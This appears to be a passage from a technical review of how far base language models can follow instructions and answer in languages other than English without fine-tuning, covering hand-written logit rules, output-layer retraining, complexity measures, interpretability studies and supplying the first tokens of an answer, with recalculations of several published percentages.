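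Small differences can also add up over a long answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of slipping into English at each token. Its chance of getting through a 30-token translation without a slip is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. For a 200-token letter to a landlord, the chance is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a slip rate of 0.1%, the chance for the same letter would be about 82%. So a model that does well on single sentences could still often slip in long answers.

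This calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assumes a constant slip rate. Each Ukrainian token makes further Ukrainian more likely, and in the English results the two models become more alike as the answer goes on. But some risk remains, as Mixtral 8x7B's switch from Chinese to German shows.

Fine-tuning may reduce the risk of sampling a token in the wrong script by changing the lower-ranked candidates. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's 30 most probable tokens at each step as it worked on school mathematics problems in Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Telugu. On average, only 38% of these tokens were in the target language's script, and in Telugu only 12% were. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was above 87%. The starting model appears to be the ordinary release of Qwen3, which has already had instruction training, so the experiment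 shows the effect of additional fine-tuning. Most of the remaining wrong-script tokens had low probabilities. They hardly matter under greedy decoding, but a model that samples thousands of tokens will occasionally produce one.

### Three hand-written rules

Even if fine-tuning changes only a few tokens, it may be hard to know which ones. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

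They tested whether the changes that produce instruction following are simple by writing them out by hand. They left Llama 2 7B as it was and multiplied its probabilities by those of a tiny second model made of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Each rule adds to or subtracts from a token's score, and p_rules comes from the total scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results. A score of +4 makes a token e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as before relative to a token with a score of zero. There were three rules:

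- Raise the score of the token that ends the answer, by an amount that grows steadily with the answer's length.
- Change the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts at every step. For instance, the rule strongly lowers "I", "We" and "Should", which the base model often used to begin mistaken refusals, and the angle bracket found in chat formatting.
- Lower the score of any token that the answer already contains.

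Hewitt and colleagues compared the result with the same base model fine-tuned on the LIMA data, using a model judge and a set of English requests called AlpacaEval. They corrected for answer length, since judges tend to favour long answers. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

| Llama 2 7B | Wins against the tuned model |
|---|---|
| No rules | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
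| Without the rule for ending | 10.4% |
| Without the rule against repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the 15 word changes | 16.3% |

None of the rules refers to the content of the request, so the knowledge of how to answer it must come from the base model. But a win rate of 24.4% is only about half the 50% that an equally good model would get, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they print really good. They also adjusted the rules by testing them on a separate set of requests, so the rules contain some information about what works.

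They found more direct evidence by fine-tuning a model on only the responses from LIMA's 1,030 examples, without the instructions. The model had no chance to learn which response goes with which instruction, yet it won 43.3% of comparisons against the model trained on the full pairs. Only a few responses start by rephrasing their instruction, which could reveal it, and removing those openings made almost no difference in a test on another model.

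The base model also did well at matching responses to instructions. It assigned an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model can evidently tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one, but it assigns even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question.

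Narrower training also worked to a limited extent. A model trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests, and one trained on school mathematics won 23.7%. A model trained on chess games won only 2.1%, because it answered almost everything with a chess game.

Llama 2's training data is secret and may already have included instruction data, which could explain some of this. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the training experiments with an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. Training on responses alone raised that model's win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on hidden instruction data.

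The rules would need adapting for other languages, because the 15 words mostly suit English. For Ukrainian or Hindi, a developer could add an equally simple rule that lowers the score of every token in Latin letters. That rule wouldn't help with French or Basque, which use the same alphabet as English, and it wouldn't improve the quality of the Hindi. Hewitt and colleagues didn't try this or any other rule about language.

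### Retraining only the output layer

These experiments show that a lot of instruction following is easy to bring out, but they don't measure how much is left over. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure it by drawing a line inside the network. The layers of a model turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, h = f(x). A final matrix, W, turns those numbers into a score for each token:

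scores = W · h

They define knowledge as superficial if a change to W alone can capture it. Only the earlier layers combine information from different parts of the text, so changing W can change the words the model uses to express a given internal state, but not how the model arrived at that state.

To extract the superficial part, they froze the base model and added a trainable matrix ΔW to its output matrix. They trained ΔW to minimise the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. They used the chat model's probabilities instead of new reference answers to avoid adding facts from elsewhere.

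The table gives Llama 2's scores on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people to make common mistakes. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

| | Maths, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | Maths, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 6.6% | 23% |
| Base model with ΔW | 14.0% | 66% | 22.6% | 55% |
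| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 32.4% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that the new output layer recovered, on average, 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the gain on harmful requests, where the 7B base model gave harmful answers 66% of the time and both the chat model and the base model with ΔW gave none.

In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, and the model has to work out the total. The base model only adds up the three prices per dozen. With ΔW, it begins "To find the total cost" and works out each subtotal correctly, but then adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model gets the correct total, 694. The output layer supplied the step-by-step layout, which helped, but not the correct addition.

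Consistent with this, the base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, where ΔW removed nearly all of the divergence. It removed less later in the answer. If openings are largely a matter of style, supplying them in a prompt should help a good deal, but it may not fix later errors that come from weaker reasoning.

The definition is open to question, though, because "superficial" here means late in the network, and a late change can still be large. With 4,096 numbers in h and 32,000 tokens, ΔW for the 7B model contains about 131 million trained numbers. The chat model had also received preference training, so the 58% and 78% don't measure the effect of SFT alone. All four benchmarks, the two in the table and two for harmful or toxic text, are in English.

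### Counting the missing information in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* uses a definition based on how much information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score. This definition doesn't depend on where in the network a change occurs.

A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a way of scoring the outputs. The complexity of T at performance δ is the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ on it:

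C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use the weights θ of a trained model at no cost, the minimum becomes the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. No fixed boundary separates short from long, so the researchers plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

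No method can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built many programs and measured them, which gives upper limits on it. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others contained the trained weights of a LoRA adapter. The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, and didn't count standard software libraries.

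The models tested were SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. All were taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the midtraining in which Olmo 3 receives instruction data. The tasks were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and IFEval, a set of instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied.

Adding a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. That program is 499 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text. In mathematics, Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% with a 4,358-bit program, while none of the three models scored above 29.6% without one.

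The models needed far longer programs to follow instructions. Their best scores on IFEval took slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is about 2,500 times the size of a 1,000-token prompt that compresses to 4 bits a token. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, though their gains were modest. Training examples did best in the middle range, and adapters did best among the longest programs.

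This suggests that prompting alone may not be enough, but doesn't prove it. The researchers may have missed a shorter program that does as well on IFEval.

They also measured how much the developers' own later training helped. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million on IFEval. In the tuned model, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. Later training made these abilities much easier to reach, and for SmolLM3 it also raised the best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. But the developers of both models included training data for these two benchmarks, which may account for some of the improvement.

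The researchers also applied their measure to Chen and colleagues' output layer. For Olmo 3 7B, retraining only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives. The researchers see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a linear change at the output can reach. Mathematics could therefore be less superficial by Chen and colleagues' definition and quite superficial by the researchers' own, without any conflict in the data.

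French translation is the only task in these formal tests that involves a language other than English. Lin and colleagues' token ranks and the results for the hand-written rules and the retrained output layer all come from English requests. French also has more training data than most languages other than English, so 499 bytes may be far too low for Ukrainian or Basque. As in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the source sentence already contains the content of the answer.

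### What happens inside the network

Studies of these models' internals provide more evidence on other languages, but usually for tasks much simpler than answering a request.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examined where a model switches into the target language, using TunedLens to convert the state of each layer into a prediction of the next token. When the model answered in the right language, tokens of that language overtook English ones only in the last few layers. When it was about to slip into the wrong language, English tokens stayed ahead through the final layer. Because the failure comes after most of the model's processing, a small push towards the right language could plausibly often be enough to prevent it. However, the analysis looked at confusion at a single point in an answer, so it doesn't show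 that the rest of the answer would have been good.

Following the instruction may need changes further back in the model. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared the base version of OLMo 2 with two tuned versions, one after SFT and one after preference training as well. Their main tasks were simple English ones, such as giving the opposite of an adjective. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the instruction, then copied it into a run with the adjective but no instruction. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the copied state must have contained the instruction.

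This worked in the base model too. A simple classifier could also tell from the internal states which task an instruction described, with more than 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how the information travelled through attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Different instructions used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different heads in the later ones. They conclude that a base model can represent an instruction, but needs instruction tuning for that representation to select the right route through the later layers.

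The word "indispensable" is hard to reconcile with Hewitt and colleagues' rules, which got Llama 2 to follow instructions to some extent without changing its internals. Differences between the models may explain the conflict, since Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced these routes only in models with 1 billion parameters. Or tuning may strengthen routes that a larger base model already uses unreliably.

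For languages other than English, it matters whether tuning builds new connections between languages or relies on existing ones. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make a verb agree with its subject, as in "I speak" and "he speaks", across 29 languages. They gave a model a prompt with one pronoun, replaced the output of a single attention head with its output for a different pronoun, and measured how far this shifted the model toward the verb ending that goes with the second pronoun. Repeating this for every head showed which heads were important for agreement in each language.

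Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. The models therefore use many of the same heads for this task in languages such as Spanish, Finnish and Hindi. The overlap grew during the pretraining of BLOOM, a multilingual model. Gidi and colleagues also compared five base models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with their tuned versions on a smaller set of languages. Tuning changed the similarity between languages only a little, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

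That favours the view that pretraining creates the shared structure and tuning leaves it mostly unchanged. But the comparison is indirect, because they measured how similar the languages were within each model and didn't check whether a tuned model used the same heads as its base model. Tuning could in principle have moved the computation to other heads in every language at once. They also analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly, and verb endings are a very small part of following an instruction.

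*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found a less uniform pattern, using four measures of how far a model uses the same internal representations for different languages. Tuning made a negligible difference in Qwen3 and SmolLM3, but in the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, one measure rose from 0.21 to 0.84. That measure is the share of tokens whose internal states fit another language's region better than their own language's. The largest BLOOM model tested, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 0.79 without tuning, so tuning may have given the small model something that larger ones get from pretraining.

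The jump may be partly an artifact of the measure, which depends mainly on the few directions in which a model's internal states vary most. These directions can carry little information about language. XGLM, a multilingual model, scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English model OPT, although skills learned in English carried over to other languages much better in XGLM.

Holmström and colleagues therefore recommend a different measure, which counts how many of the five nearest neighbours of each token's internal state belong to other languages. To test it, they fine-tuned 21 base models on English tasks, such as reading comprehension, and scored them in up to nine other languages. The measure, taken on the base models, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those scores. A developer might be able to use it before fine-tuning to judge how well English training is likely to carry over to other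 languages, at least for tasks with short, fixed answers.

Fine-tuning may do more for a language that pretraining covered poorly. *LuxInstruct* (2025) fine-tuned several models to answer in Luxembourgish, using 145,793 examples with instructions in Luxembourgish and 391,551 with instructions in English, French or German. Afterwards, the models' internal representations of Luxembourgish were on average closer to those of the other three languages. English and French instructions had the largest effect. German instructions often had less effect than Luxembourgish ones, even though German is the most closely related of the three to Luxembourgish. The gain varied between models. Its cause is uncertain because every example also trained the model on more Luxembourgish text, and plain Luxembourgish text might have had a similar effect.

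## Supplying the first words of the answer

Fine-tuning changes the opening of an answer more than the rest of it. If something else supplies the opening, a base model may be able to write the rest without fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues based their method, PRETTY ("prefix text as a yarn"), on this idea. With one or two tokens supplied, Llama 2 7B translated about as well as the version they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. But the best tokens came from systems that could already translate, and they tested only fixed tasks, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended requests such as the letter to a landlord.

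### The procedure

The method has four steps, which the user repeats for every request:

1. Write the instruction, including the sentence to translate.
2. Get the first one or two tokens of a plausible answer from another source.
3. Put them after the instruction, where the answer should begin.
4. Let the base model continue from there.

Adding "Ми" ("we") after the instruction for the sentence about diabetic mice makes the base model continue in Ukrainian instead of English. Its output means roughly "We finally had mice that don't have diabetes, which used to be diabetics". It leaves out the age of the mice, turns "now have" into "finally had" and misspells a verb. The fine-tuned model does no better. It includes the age, four months, but applies it to "we" instead of the mice.

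The aim is to find a prefix that makes the base model's continuation about as probable as the tuned model's answer:

P(y | instruction, prefix; base model) ≈ P(y | instruction; tuned model)

A good prefix depends on the sentence, so the user can't reuse one as they would a prompt. They need a source that supplies a new prefix for each sentence.

The name is easy to confuse with prefix tuning, which is a kind of fine-tuning. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, Snegha A, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained 1.23 million numbers on English examples of each task. These numbers act as extra context in a model's later layers and don't correspond to any words. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 49.9% to 78.7%, averaged over 15 languages. PRETTY, by contrast, supplies ordinary tokens and trains nothing in the base model.

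### Where the tokens come from

Zhan and colleagues tried tokens from three kinds of source:

- A tuned version of the same model. This is useful for testing whether the base model can continue a good opening, but anyone who has the tuned model could simply use its whole answer.
- A small model built for the task. For translation this was the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a model that Meta trained to translate between about 200 languages. For summaries it was a version of the multilingual model mT5, already trained on the collection that supplied the test. For tagging it was Unicoder.
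- A bilingual dictionary. The program looks up the first word of the source sentence. If the dictionary doesn't have it, the program moves on to the first word that it does have. The English–Ukrainian dictionary has 32,685 entries. For summaries, another program first picked out keywords from the article.

They supplied two tokens from a model for translation and summaries, because the first might be only a quotation mark or a number. They supplied one token when using the dictionary, and one label for tagging. When they tested one to five NLLB tokens in four translation directions, scores generally rose with each added token, and two tokens seemed to be the turning point.

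Text borrowed from another source can stop partway through what the base model would normally treat as a single token. This can happen at the end of a whole word in Chinese, which is written without spaces, or between the parts of a German compound. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) measured the effect of such breaks on translation from English into both languages, and on code. The models assigned the correct continuation at most a tenth of its usual probability, and their accuracy fell by at least 30%. A tester should therefore check that the supplied text ends at one of the model's normal token boundaries.

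### Translation results

The main test used Flores-101, a set of sentences with human translations in 101 languages. Zhan and colleagues scored the output with spBLEU, a version of BLEU for comparing many languages, and with COMET, a trained model that rates translations. The table gives spBLEU scores for Llama 2 7B in four of the eight translation directions they tested.

| Llama 2 7B | English to Ukrainian | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | German to French |
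|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.2 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Better template | 11.0 | 5.9 | 24.3 | 22.2 |
| Dictionary token | 18.1 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 18.3 |
| Tuned model's tokens | 23.0 | 13.3 | 23.7 | 28.2 |
| NLLB's tokens | 24.1 | 14.2 | 24.0 | 29.1 |
| After SFT on Alpaca | 24.0 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 29.8 |

In Ukrainian, the base model went from producing almost no translation to scoring as well as the fine-tuned model when it was given two tokens. If a Ukrainian sentence takes 50 tokens, those two are only 4% of it, so the base model must have written nearly all the text that earned the score. The differences between the last two rows are small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they don't show whether supplying NLLB's tokens works better or worse than fine-tuning.

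Prefix tokens did not improve translation from Chinese into English. The template alone, ending in "English Translation:", scored 24.3 from Chinese and 34.2 from Ukrainian, compared with 23.5 and 34.4 after SFT. A developer who only needs translation into English could use the template alone. The template did worse than the plain instruction for translation into Chinese, so a prompt that helps in one direction may not help in another.

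Supplying one word looked up in a dictionary did better than the template in four of the eight directions (English into Ukrainian, English into Chinese, French into German and Portuguese into Chinese) and worse in the other four. From Portuguese into Chinese it still scored only 5.0, below the plain instruction's 7.3, although that dictionary was by far the largest, with 322,987 entries. Word order may partly explain this, since the first word of a Portuguese sentence often doesn't belong at the start of the Chinese one.

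Zhan and colleagues' claim that dictionary tokens beat "costly prompt engineering" holds for one of their summary percentages, in the four translation directions that involve English. Average spBLEU in those directions was slightly higher with the template (18.9 versus 18.6). In the four directions without English, the template had the higher average on both measures.

Mistral 7B gave similar results for English to Ukrainian. The base model scored 0.3 unaided, and the Instruct version scored 20.3. The base model rose to 20.1 with a dictionary token, 23.1 with the Instruct version's tokens and 24.9 with NLLB's. From Portuguese into Chinese, NLLB's tokens raised the base model from 0.4 to 13.6, but the Instruct version was a weak baseline for that pair, scoring only 3.3.

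### What "% of SFT" measures

The paper sums up each method in one figure, its performance as a percentage of the tuned model's. With NLLB's tokens, Llama 2 reaches 100.9% in the directions that involve English and 100.4% in the others. To get these figures, Zhan and colleagues divide the base model's score by the tuned model's for every direction and every measure, then average the ratios:

% of SFT = 100 · (1/n) · Σ (base model's score / tuned model's score)

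With four directions and two measures, n is 8. These are the eight ratios for plain Llama 2, worked out from the published scores:

| | English to Chinese | English to Ukrainian | Chinese to English | Ukrainian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 57% | 1% | 51% | 27% |
| COMET | 89% | 39% | 87% | 69% |

Their average is 52.5%, which is the published figure. It overstates how well the plain base model does compared with the tuned one, since the plain model produces almost no Ukrainian. COMET raises the average because it gives even useless output a fairly high score. The plain model's Ukrainian output scored 32.4 on COMET, which is 39% of the tuned model's 83.3. With spBLEU alone, the average falls to 34%.

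The measure also has the opposite fault. A very low score for the tuned model makes a ratio huge, and one such ratio can dominate the average. Mistral with NLLB's tokens reaches 124.6% in the directions that involve English and 153.8% in the others. Much of the excess over 100% in both figures comes from translation into Chinese, which the Instruct version does badly. The first figure falls to about 105% without English to Chinese, and the second to about 114% without Portuguese to Chinese.

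### News text from after the model's release

Since Llama 2 might have seen the Flores sentences during pretraining, Zhan and colleagues repeated the translation test on WMT23, a 2023 competition whose reference translations came out after the model. The WMT23 scores are ordinary BLEU and can't be compared with the spBLEU scores above.

| Llama 2 7B | English to Ukrainian | English to Chinese | English to Hebrew |
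|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Dictionary token | 9.4 | 22.8 | 0.7 |
| Tuned model's tokens | 12.1 | 24.7 | 1.3 |
| NLLB's tokens | 12.5 | 24.7 | 2.3 |
| After SFT on Alpaca | 12.8 | 25.9 | 2.3 |

The Ukrainian and Chinese results hold up, so memorised test sentences can't be the main explanation for them. Every method fails in Hebrew, where neither a good opening nor English instruction data made up for what Llama 2 lacked. Starting the answer with NLLB's tokens gives the same score as fine-tuning, but that score is only 2.3, so the translations are probably useless.

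A ratio hides this failure too, because 2.3 divided by 2.3 is 100%. The published percentages for this test also don't follow from the published scores. They are 59.5% for the plain model, 86.8% with dictionary tokens, 94.9% with the tuned model's tokens and 98.5% with NLLB's, but averaging the six ratios gives about 46%, 76%, 89% and 99%. The correction barely changes the result for NLLB's tokens but lowers the other three.

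### Summaries in another language

The summarisation test used CrossSum, a collection of news articles paired with summaries in other languages. Even the tuned models couldn't produce stable output for this task, so Zhan and colleagues put the same finished example into every prompt.

With that example, and no prefix tokens, plain Llama 2 was already ahead of the Alpaca version. Its average over four directions was 3.1 against 2.6 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words shared with the reference summary. On ROUGE-L, which looks for longer shared sequences, it scored 8.7 against 7.4. On LaSE, a measure made for comparing summaries across languages, it scored 15.5 against 9.1. (The paper prints 7.6 and 12.1 for the plain model's last two averages, but its own columns add up to 8.7 and 15.5.)

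The paper gives the plain model's lead as 262.4% of SFT. Most of this comes from summarising Arabic articles in Russian, where the Alpaca version scored 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3 on the three measures. The plain model scored 0.6, 4.1 and 15.5, about 6, 8 and 12 times as high, though these scores are also poor, apart perhaps from the last. Averaging all twelve ratios from the printed scores gives 296%, not 262.4%. Rounding may explain the difference, since a score printed as 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15.

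Two other calculations avoid the problem. One averages each measure over the four directions before dividing, and the other leaves out Arabic to Russian.

| Llama 2 7B with one example | Published % of SFT | From the averages | Without Arabic to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix tokens | 262.4% | 136% | 105% |
| Tuned model's tokens | 106.3% | 115% | 122% |
| Dictionary tokens | 387.5% | 161% | 143% |
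| Small summarising model's tokens | 490.6% | 194% | 163% |

The small model's tokens gave the best results in all three languages, so they probably help. But the gain is much smaller than the published figures suggest, and that model had already been trained on CrossSum, so its openings may also match the style of the reference summaries. The tuned model's tokens seem harmful in Chinese and Hindi, where they lowered every score, but helpful in Portuguese, where they raised every score.

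In Hindi, adding a prefix made little difference. ROUGE-2 was 1.6 both without a prefix and with the small model's tokens, while the Alpaca version scored 1.7. As with Hebrew, the base model seems to have had little ability that the tokens could bring out.

### Labelling the words of a sentence

The last task was tagging each word's part of speech in French, Chinese, Portuguese, Russian and Arabic sentences. The labels were the same for all five languages, so the model didn't have to write in the target language. The test therefore measures how well a model understands a sentence and keeps to a format. Zhan and colleagues supplied the label of the first word.

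The F1 score, which combines precision with completeness, averaged 34.6 across the five languages for plain Llama 2 and 36.5 for the Alpaca version. A first label from the Alpaca version raised the score to 40.8, and one from Unicoder raised it to 46.6.

Tagging has a known right answer, so the researchers could check the supplied labels. Unicoder's labels were right 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the language. The Alpaca version's labels were right at most 18.3% of the time, and only 3.7% of the time in Portuguese. (Within each source, the French and Chinese figures are identical, which may be a copying error.) The mostly wrong Portuguese labels still raised the F1 score from 33.2 to 45.3. French and Russian also improved by more than 10 points, while Chinese and Arabic got slightly worse.

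Zhan and colleagues conclude that a wrong prefix doesn't lead to a long run of further mistakes. That seems fair. A wrong label can still show the model where labels go and which abbreviations to use, so part of the benefit probably comes from the format. The extra gain from Unicoder's labels suggests that correctness also matters.

### How much of the credit belongs to the base model?

The best results come when a system that can already do the task supplies the opening. The paper doesn't report NLLB's results alone, so we can't tell whether Llama 2 translates better with two of NLLB's tokens than NLLB does by itself. For tagging, Llama 2 with Unicoder's help is probably no better than Unicoder alone. Unicoder labelled the first word correctly in 88.9% of French sentences, while Llama 2's precision with Unicoder's help was 59.3%. Unicoder's accuracy on whole sentences may differ from its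 accuracy on first words, but the gap is large.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how much information someone must add to a model, and the same measure can be applied here. Two tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most 30 bits, but the program that chooses them for each new sentence has to include NLLB, whose 600 million parameters take up 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The dictionary is much smaller and can't translate sentences, so the dictionary results are the best evidence in the paper that the base model itself can translate. One looked-up word raised the English to Ukrainian score from 0.2 to 18.1, about three quarters of what SFT achieved.

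The supplied tokens might only switch the model into the right language, in which case any Ukrainian or Chinese word should work. Zhan and colleagues tested this for English to Chinese by starting the answer with random Chinese tokens.

| Opening | spBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 72.0 |
| Random modal verb | 8.0 | 68.3 |
| Random adverb | 6.4 | 63.7 |
| Random token | 6.2 | 57.1 |

None of these openings helped much, and most did harm, so a useful prefix has to be related to the answer. But the paper doesn't report this test for Ukrainian, where it would have been more informative. Plain Llama 2 already scored 7.7 in this direction, more than half its score after SFT, so it must often have been writing Chinese without help. In Ukrainian it started from 0.2. If a random Ukrainian word had raised that to 10, much of the benefit there would have come from getting the model to write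 in Ukrainian.

The comparison with fine-tuning is narrower than "% of SFT" suggests, because the researchers fine-tuned only on Alpaca's English data, not on Ukrainian instructions or translations. Of the four positions set out at the start, the experiment compares elicitation with English-only SFT, so it can't show that elicitation matches training in the target language. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which sometimes refused requests, scored only 18.1 when translating from English to Ukrainian.

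The paper also covers a narrow range of models and languages. It mentions eight languages, but the Flores translations go into only six: English, Chinese, Ukrainian, French, German and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic, the two with the least pretraining text, appear only in the summaries and the tagging. Both base models are 7B and date from 2023. Nobody seems to have published a replication on a base model from 2025 or 2026. Supplying the first words may help a newer model less because it follows plain instructions more often, or help it more because it handles the language better.

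### Open-ended requests

Nobody seems to have published a test of one- or two-token prefixes on a base model given open-ended requests in languages other than English. The closest experiments either use English or start from tuned models.

For English, *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) has a small tuned model add words throughout the answer. The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, 0.4 for Llama 2. The small model then adds one word, and the base model continues. In one example, Llama 2 70B gets a sum about basketball trials wrong on its own. With "Sure, I'd" added at the start and "So, let's" a little later, the 70B model works through the steps and gets the sum right.

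The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens. Across 11 English benchmarks, the 70B base model averaged 33.8 alone and 57.9 with help from the 7B chat model. The 7B chat model averaged 42.5 alone, and the 70B chat model averaged 56.7. On open-ended English requests, a model judge rated the combination about as highly as the large tuned models.

The method might work less well when the base model has to switch languages. It uses the small model only where the base model is unsure, but when Llama 2 continues in English instead of translating as asked, it often gives the English token a high probability. The method would then not use the small model at that point. A developer could avoid this by always taking the first word from the small model, as PRETTY does.

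Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, gave the base model a much longer opening. A tuned 3-billion-parameter model drafts the answer, and the base model takes over once it finds the draft probable enough. The test is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to six successive draft tokens:

(p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅ · p₆)^(1/6) ≥ 0.8

On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 70B won 2.5% of length-corrected comparisons with reference answers on its own, 9.8% with a prompt of hand-picked examples, and 23.7% when the small model drafted its openings. These drafts could run to 512 tokens, and results improved when Song and colleagues had the base model take over later, so some of the quality of these answers must come from the small model's own writing. On school mathematics problems, the base model took over earlier, and drafting left Llama 3 70B's accuracy unchanged at 82.2%.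 These results suggest that open-ended requests may need a longer opening than translation does.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* tested the effect of replacing a single token in answers to open-ended requests in 15 languages. It used a tuned rather than a base model, Llama 3 8B, which often answers such requests in English. The researchers found the point where an answer switched language and replaced that token with one from a version of the model fine-tuned on several languages. This raised the share of answers entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%. The share rose from 34% to 86% in Italian, but only from 8% to 37% in Hindi. The multilingual version itself reached 96.8%.

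So one token helps considerably even when the answer has no source sentence to follow, but nearly a third of the answers still contained a line in the wrong language. The test measured only the language of the answers, and their quality may have changed differently. The tokens again came from a model that could already do the task.

A filter can check the whole answer instead of only its start. *Language Confusion Gate* examined the points where Qwen3-8B, another tuned model, slipped into the wrong script during translation. The wrong token was the most probable one 56.7% of the time, so greedy decoding wouldn't have prevented those errors. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. The researchers trained a small network to predict which scripts were suitable at each step and block the others, without changing the language model's weights. In a larger Qwen3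 model, this reduced the share of translations with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. The filter sorts tokens only into broad groups, such as Latin or Chinese and Japanese, so it can't stop a French answer from turning into English or a Ukrainian one into Russian.

### Choosing the language in which a model reasons

Supplied openings have become common for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. These models tend to think in English whatever the language of the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes two remedies: asking the model in the prompt to think in German, or beginning its thinking with a short German sentence. It cites earlier work that found the supplied sentence more effective. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), the French opening is "D'accord, je vais essayer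 de trouver une solution" ("Okay, I will try to find a solution").

These openings would suit almost any problem, so the user can write one per language without using another model. They work because reasoning, unlike a translation, can start with a stock phrase. This difference may be why random tokens failed for translation.

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how supplying the first words affects accuracy. They collected the phrases each model most often used to begin reasoning in a given language, such as "Primero" in Spanish, and supplied them as openings. The models then nearly always reasoned in the intended language. The table gives the average accuracy of four tuned models on 500 mathematics problems that the researchers machine-translated.

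| Language of the problem | English opening | Opening in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% |

The opening controlled which language a model reasoned in, but not how well it reasoned in that language. Accuracy fell most in Swahili, and the effect varied a lot between models. QwQ-32B did slightly better on Spanish problems when it reasoned in Spanish (93.2% against 92.2%), while an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 80.2% to 46.8%. Checking only the language of the output would have missed these differences.

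Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) added a phrase to the prompt asking the model to reason in the user's language. Even the best models they tried, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Cohere's Command A+, didn't always comply. They note that such methods work to a limited extent in languages with plenty of data and less well in others. They then fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter base model, and it reasoned in the user's language over 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which they had no reasoning examples.

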